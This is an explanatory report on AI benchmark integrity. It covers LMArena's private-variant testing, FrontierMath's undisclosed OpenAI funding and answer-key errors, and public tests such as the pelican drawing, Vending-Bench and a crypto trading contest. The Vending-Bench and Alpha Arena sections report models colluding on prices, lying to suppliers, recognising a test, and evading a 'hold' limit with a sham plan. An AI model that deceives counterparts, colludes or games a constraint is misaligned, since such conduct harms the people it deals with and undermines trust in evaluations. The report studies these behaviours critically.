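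To measure how much the site's data help a model, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training. Data from the site made up 0% of the first copy's training mix, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against a small Llama model, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain quoted in the paper's abstract.

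The gain is far larger than chance would produce with 500 prompts. It did not carry over to MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, where the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. This suggests that the extra data taught the model how to answer this kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable. MMLU is a narrow check, though, because it has no open-ended writing. A company that started with a better training mix might also gain less.

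Some prompts also recur. Of 197,217 single-question prompts sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January. One month's prompts are therefore useful preparation for the next month's, although a changing test is still harder to memorise than a fixed one.

### Models that stop competing

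The site cannot keep showing visitors every old model. It officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by the spring of 2025. These included 80% of proprietary models and 87% to 89% of the others, a smaller difference than one would expect from the complaint about unequal treatment.

Retiring models can distort ratings because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same. If model A beat model B when most prompts were in English, and B now beats model C on prompts in Chinese and Russian, it doesn't follow that A would beat C today. In a simulation with four invented models, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of tasks halfway through 2,000 comparisons. Removing one model at that point changed the order of all the others. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that such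 errors can happen but not how large they are on the real leaderboard.

### LMArena's reply

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company thanked the researchers for some of their recommendations and disputed several claims.

Its best point concerns the size of the advantage from private testing. One of the paper's summaries says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but its description of the same simulation gives about 50 points for 20 variants. Both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. LMArena estimates that selection adds about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, while the paper's appendix gives 17.7 for identical variants, using an approximation that overestimates the gain for so few variants. The table's figure of 14 lies between the two.

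LMArena is also right that the 17-point difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a builder who submits several copies and keeps the best is exploiting that noise.

LMArena objects that the training experiment used ArenaHard, which relies on an AI judge and is not the leaderboard. This is a fair objection to reading the 112% as a gain in Arena rating, though the paper's abstract names ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues had already reported that ArenaHard results correlate 98.6% with Arena's rankings. However, that correlation comes from existing models and might be weaker for a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt.

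The dispute over the share of open models is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena puts the share at 40.9%, not 8.8%, and says the lower figure leaves out models such as Llama. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, which add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena denies having an unstated policy and says that it published its rules on unreleased models on 1 March 2024. In the same reply, it promises that a future version of the rules will "explicitly state" that all builders may test multiple variants. The earlier rules evidently left this unclear, which supports the researchers' complaint that some builders didn't know they could do this.

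Chatbot Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says that any builder can test as many models as the site has room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers' evidence shows which companies tested models, but not that the site turned anyone away. However, several of Cohere's tests were part of the study, and Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before. Even if the policy is open to every company, it favours those that know about it and can afford to train dozens of variants.

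LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is a sensible way to run a free website, but whatever the site's intentions, the builders already in the lead collect the most data.

Cohere had an interest in the outcome, because its models compete on the leaderboard and its researchers thought the site was showing one of them too rarely. They disclosed this, and their co-authors included researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other universities. In slides for NeurIPS, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale user voting "can provide a valuable signal" if done right.

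### The new rules

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish the score of every variant, including those that builders never release, and to limit each builder to a few variants at a time, such as three. If a builder tested three identical copies and kept the best score, luck would raise that score by only 0.85 standard errors on average. They also asked the site to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, to choose pairs mainly where more votes would reduce uncertainty, and to list every retired model.

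LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly, but in its reply it did not agree to limit variants or publish every score. It said it had always published results only for models that the public can use. This is reasonable for users, who don't need ratings for models they can't get. But the site could report how many variants a developer had tested, without naming or rating them, so that readers would know how selective a result was.

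It also planned to label a rating "provisional" until the released model received 2,000 new votes, if the builder had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Under its earlier practice, a model could join the leaderboard after 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. The standard error after 2,000 votes is 7.8 points, so the highest rating among 27 identical copies would be about 16 points too high on average. Another 2,000 votes would reduce the error to about 8 points. A builder that tested exactly 10 copies would get no label, though its highest-rated copy would start with an average advantage of 12 points.

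## FrontierMath and the disclosure of its funding

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, announced in November 2024. Epoch AI kept almost all of the problems private so that companies could not train models on them. But OpenAI had paid for the work, owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after OpenAI had announced a record score.

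### Problems that take experts hours or days

More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems to FrontierMath, on subjects from number theory to algebraic geometry. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) say a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. A model can write and run code while it works. It then submits a whole number or another exact object, such as a matrix, and a program checks this against the known solution. The answers are large or complicated enough that a guess should succeed less than 1% of the time.

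Epoch AI quoted two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who had looked at some of the hardest problems. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging", and Timothy Gowers said he had no idea how to solve the ones he saw. Their comments did not address whether the answer key was right. All six leading models that Epoch AI tested scored below 2%, and the launch chart showed these scores beside near-perfect scores on older tests.

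Epoch AI published five sample problems and took precautions to protect the rest. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss problems by email or write them in online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an Epoch AI contractor. The contractor believed most people expected the questions to stay fully private, with only Epoch AI running the test.

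### What OpenAI had paid for

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. About seven hours before the announcement, Epoch AI had posted a new version of the FrontierMath paper, which thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI, and the new one did not say that OpenAI had access to the problems.

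When the contractor's post appeared in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the organisation had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from revealing the funder or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI's promise not to train models on the problems was only verbal.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had all the statements and solutions except 50 solutions that Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI admitted that it had not done so systematically,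 and promised to tell future contributors about sponsors and data access before they took part.

In his apology, Besiroglu also made the held-out set sound closer to completion than it was. He wrote that it "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said Epoch AI was still developing it. Glazer personally believed o3's score was legitimate, but said the organization could not yet vouch for it.

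### What access is worth without training

OpenAI's Nat McAleese said that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". The timing makes this plausible, since mathematicians began writing the problems only around September 2024. Critics were more worried about later models. A company with its own copy of a good test can run every experimental model on it and keep whatever changes raise the score, without training on the answers. Its rivals get a score only when Epoch AI tests them.

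A defender quoted in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* thought OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself with a little more time. That is probably true, and companies already make their own benchmarks, but a record on an in-house test would have impressed fewer people. OpenAI's announcement benefited from the belief that FrontierMath was independent and its questions were secret.

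The contributors have the clearest grievance, because some might have refused to work for OpenAI and others might have asked for more money than they would from a non-profit. The critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He demanded that OpenAI explain how it had used its access.

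Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI. One commenter on LessWrong used the pay in Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 for improvements to the benchmark in March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Without a company's money, the benchmark might have been much smaller. This explains why Epoch AI took the money, but it doesn't explain why contributors didn't know about it.

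### Why the released o3 scored 10%

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and it scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI’s o3* that both the model and the problem set had changed since December.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, that the public o3 was a different model from the December preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) adds that OpenAI had adapted the public model for chat and other products, and that it had less computing power for each answer. On the first ARC-AGI test, the preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with far more, while the public model scored 53% at its medium setting. The preview had also trained on part of that benchmark's data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power.

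The questions differed too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. A score of 25% on the first set means 45 correct answers, and 10% on the second means 29. If the larger set still contained all 180 original problems, and all 29 correct answers came from those, the public model would have solved only 16% of them. The different questions therefore probably explain only part of the gap. Epoch AI also suspects that OpenAI used a better scaffold.

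OpenAI also reported a higher score than Epoch AI did for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) said the model solved over 32% of the problems when it could use a programming tool, and called the figure provisional. Epoch AI measured 11%. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini had each included two scores, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. Epoch AI's results were therefore close to the lower scores OpenAI had published.

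Glazer read the records of o3-mini's reasoning from the higher-scoring run. They were extremely long, and the model often caught its own mistakes and tried another route. This is some evidence against memorisation, because a model that had learned the answers would be unlikely to need so much work to produce them. The gap doesn't prove cheating, but Glazer was fairly sure that the public couldn't get the higher performance, so customers who saw only the 25% overestimated what they would be able to use. Meta's Llama 4 announcement had a similar problem, because it quoted the rating of a version that people couldn't download.

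Such gaps still occur. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the newer ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher score cost less ($19,000 compared with $26,000), so extra spending does not explain the difference. OpenAI advertised the 99.9% and mentioned the changed settings in a footnote. ARC Prize more usefully reported both scores.

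### What 25% meant

Private problems also make a score hard to interpret. "Don't over-update on FrontierMath results" describes a mathematician's alarm at o3's 25%. Glazer told him he expected the model to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. But o3-mini, which had a similar FrontierMath score, did worse on Hungarian school competition problems than the mathematician had in ninth grade. He tested it through the ordinary chat interface, without OpenAI's extra computing, so the comparison is not quite fair.

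He suspected that the format was partly responsible. FrontierMath needs answers that a program can check, while mathematicians mostly write proofs, and it is hard to invent problems with numerical answers that still require an original idea. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as running from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. It places research-level mathematics only in Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025. The Fields medallists had commented on research-level problems, so their remarks were a poor guide to what a quarter of the whole set involved.

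Publishing sample problems helped catch errors less than one might expect. The first sample contained a nonsensical formula that apparently nobody reported for four months. The problem's author has since corrected it and says that models seemed to understand what he meant.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

At the launch, Epoch AI reported that a second review of some problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. But in May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

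This is a high error rate for a benchmark written and reviewed by experts. Humanity's Last Exam estimated its own error rate at roughly 15%, which is much lower, although the two teams may have counted errors differently. Reviewers can hardly redo several days of work on every problem, and when the answer is one large exact number, a single slip makes it wrong. The errors probably became much easier to find once models could solve most of the problems.

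Keeping the problems private limited who could find these errors, though it didn't cause them. Epoch AI did keep a public record of smaller repairs. In January 2026, for example, it found that its grading program had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. It also fixed a public sample problem after several models correctly solved the misstated version.

### From 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4

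When Tier 4 launched, the best score was about 5%. Later scores come from three Epoch AI sources: *FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro, the page on the old version for Gemini 3 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores on the corrected version. The table converts the percentages into numbers of private problems.

| Model | Score | Problems solved | Version |
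|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 of 41 | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 of 41 | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | Corrected |

The corrections explain part of the jump between the two versions. The June revision changed or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 18 of about 30 sound problems, or 60%. By the same reasoning, the best score at launch would have been about 8%. Most of the rise since July 2025 was therefore real progress, and the tier is now saturated.

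OpenAI's access does not explain that progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also scored 87.8%, without Anthropic having OpenAI's access to the problems. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Even if all seven problems removed in June came from the held-out group, 13 would remain. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 13.

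Comparisons using the held-out problems had led to a similar conclusion for earlier models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the held-out Tier 4 problems but only 25% of those OpenAI could see, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions were held out. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. But only 53 solutions on the easier tiers were held out, so the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, and a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed.

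### Who should hold the questions

Publishing a benchmark's questions risks contamination, but keeping them private requires everyone else to trust whoever holds them. Truong and colleagues recommend following the makers of the SAT, the American college admissions test, who keep the questions private but publish the test's design. They warn that secrecy is harder to keep in AI. Testing a model through a company's servers means sending the company every question in full, whereas a student forgets most of an exam.

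A held-out set is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but it has to be large enough to detect a modest advantage, and it has to be properly hidden. OpenAI had the statements of all the private problems on the first three tiers and lacked only some of the solutions, which it could in principle have paid mathematicians to work out. A held-out set also cannot show whether a company used the other problems to steer its research.

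Independent runs are more expensive and often awkward. When Epoch AI tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it used another company's servers to protect the problems. Those servers failed so often that Epoch AI settled for a random sample of 100 problems. Eight of the 48 Tier 4 attempts by xAI's Grok 4 ran into errors, and Epoch AI generally marked such attempts wrong. xAI had paid for that test, and Epoch AI disclosed the payment and published a score of 2%. The disclosure and the published score are reassuring about Epoch AI's independence, though it still depends on companies for early access to models and sometimes for money.

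*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter system, similar to a supervised exam, in which models answer secret questions in a sealed computing environment that records everything. The organisers would commit to the questions in advance by publishing a digital fingerprint of them, then replace some after each round and release the old ones for inspection. Someone would have to keep writing good questions and maintain the system, and participants would pay for the computing. Companies would also have to run their most valuable models on machines they don't control, which many would probably refuse to do.

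Glazer has suggested a simpler routine, in which an organiser collects perhaps 30 new problems a month, tests all the models immediately and then publishes the problems. Readers could then see what the models had solved. But each month's set might be harder or easier than the last, which would make progress hard to track. The organiser would also need a steady supply of mathematicians.

Epoch AI has since turned to problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer key to leak. It launched one such collection in January 2026. According to its *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI charges for the programs that check solutions to these problems and promises to offer them to everyone on the same terms. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes another collection, of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a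 language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. In the first tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Testing one model on the full set can cost $20,400, and a problem stops being a fair test once someone publishes a proof.

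## Tests that spread as entertainment: a pelican, a vending machine and a trading contest

Some of the best-known tests of AI models produce results that anyone can judge, unlike a proof of an Erdős conjecture. People give each new model the same task, then compare pictures by eye or watch a running total of money. Simon Willison's pelican-on-a-bicycle drawing test, Andon Labs' simulated vending machine and Nof1's trading contest all became popular partly because they are fun to follow. Their makers were fairly open about the tests' limits, but some headlines and company posts were less careful.

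### A joke that lasted

Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, gives new models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file describes a picture in code, as a list of shapes and coordinates, so a language model that only writes text can still attempt a drawing. The model has to place the wheels, frame, beak and legs correctly. Many people can't draw a bicycle frame from memory, and since pelicans don't ride bicycles, there are few pictures to copy.

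The test has no scoring rule, so it isn't strictly a benchmark. Willison posts the picture and readers judge for themselves. It began as a joke, but Willison, in *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, also gave a serious reason for using it. He had counted 30 significant model releases in six months and found leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying. By August 2026, Willison had tagged 159 blog posts with the subject. His pelicans are often among the most popular comments when programmers discuss a new model on the site Hacker News, according to Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*

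Model builders noticed the pelican test too. A pelican on a bicycle appeared briefly in Google's 2025 I/O keynote, and Willison joked that the company was on to him. A pelican in a company's publicity is weaker evidence of a model's ability than one on his blog, because the company can generate a hundred drawings and show the best. Willison (2026) calls even his own version of the test "deeply unscientific".

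### Do companies train models to draw pelicans?

Willison's readers keep asking how he knows that companies don't train for his test. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) answered that they would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles, and it would be obvious if those were much worse. He also pointed out that the best models still drew laughably bad pelicans, and that Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had denied optimising for "svg art". He joked that his real plan was to trick companies into spending vast sums on cheating until one of them produced a great pelican.

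Castillo made the comparison systematically in July 2026, combining eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts. He gave each prompt to seven models three times. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two fitted together. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd of 48 combinations.

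Pelicans may be hard to draw, so Castillo also used a regression that adjusts for the difficulty of each combination. It estimates whether a company's pelicans on bicycles are better than its other drawings would suggest. The largest boost was 0.35 points, for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and could easily be due to chance. Of the 21 effects he tested, only Google's advantage on bicycles in general was significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 tests.

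This is decent evidence against crude cheating, but the margins of error average about 0.6 points, so a modest boost could have gone unnoticed. The regression also compares each company with the average of the seven, so if all seven had trained on pelicans equally, the results would look the same as if the task were easy. The 42nd place makes a large shared boost less likely. Castillo did not test some of the most expensive models, such as Claude Fable 5, which he used for the analysis.

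Broader training is more likely. Castillo reports that Google openly works on SVG drawing in general, which would improve drawings of every animal and vehicle, so neither his test nor Willison's would detect it. Such training helps anyone who wants SVG drawings, but it makes a good pelican weaker evidence of a model's other abilities.

### Running a business by email

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test by the founders of Andon Labs, does have a score. It gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine with 12 slots and a daily fee of $2. The model has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each step is easy, but Backlund and Petersson wanted to find out whether a model could keep taking sensible steps for months, which they call long-term coherence. They also wanted early warning of models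 becoming able to acquire money, since an AI system might need money before it could cause serious harm.

GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about each wholesaler. For each product, it also sets a reference price, the normal daily sales, and how strongly sales respond to price. A program calculates each day's sales from these values, adjusts the result for the weekday, season, weather and variety of goods, and adds random noise. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model being tested can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the model's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

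Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. One human volunteer, who played once for five hours, finished with $844. Sonnet's average is a poor guide to what any one run will earn, because the model ended above its starting $500 in only three of its five runs. Its worst run ended with $476, so the two unsuccessful runs finished between $476 and $500, and the three successful ones must have averaged about $3,370.

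These figures also imply a standard error of at least $700 for Sonnet's average. Sonnet led o3-mini by $1,311, less than twice that error, so five runs were too few to be confident which model was better. Backlund and Petersson did stress the variation between runs and reported each model's worst result beside its average.

### The email to the FBI

The best-known result is probably an anecdote from Sonnet's shortest run. On the morning of an expected delivery, the model tried to stock the goods before they had arrived. It decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 daily fee continued, the model, which had lost $24, wrote to the FBI to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". In another run, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave him one second to pay it back.

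These stories are funny, but they also show why the scores were low, which a table of averages would not. Most of the failures began when a model assumed that an order had arrived. A person would have recovered by checking the stock again later in the day.

Andon Labs later replaced the test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the model runs the machine for a simulated year while some suppliers try to cheat it and customers demand refunds. Models are scored only on their final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led a table of 63 models with $15,515 ± $1,074. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed with $11,182 ± $2,094 and $10,937 ± $1,181, scores too close to rank one model above the other. Epoch AI republishes the scores from this leaderboard.

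### Which model won?

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used it to promote GPT-5.5. He posted that the model had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, and that Opus 4.7 had lied to suppliers and refused refunds (Blockchain.News, *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, 2026). Altman had chosen the version that GPT-5.5 won. In the single-player test, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524.

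Press reports mixed up the two versions after an Arena round in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 came second in that round with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. It had topped the single-player leaderboard, where it had no rivals. But the headline of a RuntimeWire article, which TechFeed summarises, said Opus 5 had colluded with rivals "to win". Reece (2026) quotes a livelier TechCrunch story from the same experiment, in which Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14.

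### Lies that a question set would miss

The strongest argument for Vending-Bench is that it gives models many chances to misbehave without asking them about it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), although most models would presumably say that fixing prices is wrong. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but still lied to suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than the prices it had really paid.

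Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model still had the true figure in its context or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. This standard is sensible and more careful than the headlines. It also makes the findings less dependent on the final balance, which luck or one good supplier can change greatly.

The objection is that lying may be part of the game. Under the instructions, only the bank balance decides the result, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may treat a lie like a bluff in poker. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports a co-founder's reply that models, unlike people playing a video game, may not reliably tell a simulation from reality.

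The opposite problem arises with good behaviour. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "probably against the rules". An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude by appealing to ethics and integrity. Only Sonnet 4.5's reason would clearly apply outside a test.

### Six models with $10,000 each

In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency in a contest called Alpha Arena, and published their trades and written reasoning live. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains the rules. Every two or three minutes, each model received the same market data and its own account balance, but no news. It could bet on the price of six coins rising or falling, and could borrow to make larger bets.

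The table gives the final balances implied by the profits and losses in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*, and the founder's figures from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Benzinga | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
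| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The two lists disagree about whether Grok or Gemini came fourth. On either list, the group lost more than a quarter of its money.

Journalists interpreted the results differently. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* noted that the only two profitable models were Chinese, while Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* criticized LLMs as a group.

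Nof1 had warned that early successes "may be the result of luck" and listed the short period, the small sample and the choice of prompt among the contest's flaws. It also wanted AI research to move towards real-world tests. AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025) reports Nof1's argument that markets are the ultimate test of intelligence.

### How far luck can go in 17 days

Nof1 published a prompt, timed at 10:10 on 19 October in New York, that records 2,399 minutes of trading up to then. The contest therefore began at about 18:11 on 17 October, which was already 18 October in Asia. It was due to end at 17:00 on 3 November, 11 minutes short of 17 days after it began, allowing for the end of daylight saving time.

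Suppose a model has no skill, so that its average daily return is zero, and that its daily returns have a standard deviation of 5%. If each day's result is independent of the last, the standard deviation over the contest is

5% × √17 = 20.6%

Qwen's gain of 22.3% is only slightly larger than that. A single trader without skill would do at least as well about 14% of the time. If six such traders made independent bets, at least one would match or beat Qwen's gain about 59% of the time. The real models sometimes made similar bets, which lowers this figure, but a winning gain like Qwen's would still be unremarkable. Luck could also easily explain the 17-point gap between Qwen and DeepSeek.

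The assumed daily standard deviation of 5% is probably too low for some of the models. Claude's account grew by about 20% in under 16 hours on 19 and 20 October. By then it held bets worth $91,219 on an account of $12,296, so a 2% fall in the coins' prices would have cost it about 15% of its money. The account was up 23% on the third day of the contest and finished down at least 31%. With a daily standard deviation of 10%, luck alone would produce swings of about 41% over the contest.

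More contests would help, but how many depends on how skilled the model is. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage at the 5% significance level. This requires about

n = (2.8 × 20.6 / g)²

contests, where g is the model's true average gain per contest in percent. The table keeps the assumption of 5% a day.

| True average gain per contest | Contests needed | Total trading time |
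|---|---|---|
| 22.3% | 7 | 4 months |
| 10% | 34 | 19 months |
| 5% | 134 | 6 years |
| 1% | about 3,300 | 155 years |

Even the trader in the last row is very good, since 1% every 17 days comes to about 24% a year. Seven contests would be enough only if Qwen's result was typical of its true ability, which is unlikely because it was the best of six entrants. The contests also have to take place at different times. Running a hundred copies of Qwen in the same 17 days would average out its inconsistent decisions, but all the copies would face the same market.

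### Later contests

Nof1 next ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology shares. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), which carried the Bloomberg story, only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital. If profit and loss were equally likely and the results were independent, six or fewer profits would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The results weren't independent, because the models traded in the same market, but the general finding that these models lost money has much better support than any ranking of them.

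Trading costs are a likely reason. In trial runs before the first contest, Nof1 found that models made many small gains that fees erased. It changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger bets, but Gemini still traded 238 times in the contest, compared with 38 for Claude. In a later contest, Qwen traded 1,418 times and Grok 158.

Many others have set up similar contests. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two. One would expect roughly this result if most models lose slightly and luck produces a winner each time. The blog's author, Jim Moran, thinks most of the contests are too short and noisy for firm conclusions.

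Nof1 sells a system that helps people build their own trading agents, so the contest advertised a related product. Its founder, Jay Azhang, was still blunt about the results, saying that language models "can't really make money by themselves". He added that they need elaborate software and data to have a chance, which was also a reason to buy his system.

The trial runs produced some useful findings that don't depend on who won. Several models read price data in the wrong order, even when the prompt explained the order. Nof1 also tried limiting models to three "hold" choices in a row, but Gemini 2.5 Flash got around the limit by issuing a meaningless new plan and then holding again. Other researchers could check these findings cheaply and without risking money.

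### What the shows cost

Castillo spent about $80 on his experiment, or 8 cents a drawing. At that price, anyone can repeat Willison's test instead of trusting a company's chart. Vending-Bench is more expensive. One simulated year cost $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so a reliable average over several runs can cost thousands of dollars. The models in the first Alpha Arena lost about $17,000 between them, a small sum for international press coverage and a small fraction of the estimated cost of reviewing GDPval's tasks.

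Public attention to these tests is useful. People who will never read about calibration errors can see that a model has drawn a bicycle without pedals, or that it can't tell whether a delivery has arrived. They may learn more about what models do from such mistakes than from a two-point rise on a science exam.

### Training for a famous demonstration

Simple demonstrations are popular, but they are also easy to prepare for, because the prompt is public and never changes, and a company has weeks or months before its next release. A model that finally draws the pedals gives people a picture to share on launch day, even if nothing else has improved. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the pelican soon reappeared on social media, along with other familiar requests such as a copy of Minecraft or a ball bouncing inside a rotating box. The incentive to train for a test grows as the test becomes better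 known, though Castillo found little sign that companies had trained specifically for pelicans.

Changing the task is the obvious defence, and it takes almost no effort for drawings. Willison announced a new pelican benchmark in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* (Willison, 2025). He has also encouraged a joke collection of mislabelled training pictures, including one labelled "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1" that shows a bear on a snowboard (Willison, 2026).

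Vending-Bench is harder to change, and at least one model has recognised it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which recalled from the original paper that every product has a reference price and a set response to price changes. It also suspected, correctly in some cases, that failed suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. Even so, it placed small orders, paid about 40% more for the same goods and came 12th with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to the model's caution.

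Other benchmark makers have also taken up the idea. *AutoVend* (2026), a new test of models that run vending machines, lists Merchant-Bench, StoreBench, Business Arena, E-Commerce Bench and RetailBench as related benchmarks. It makes the fair criticism that a final balance shows little about why a model succeeded or failed.

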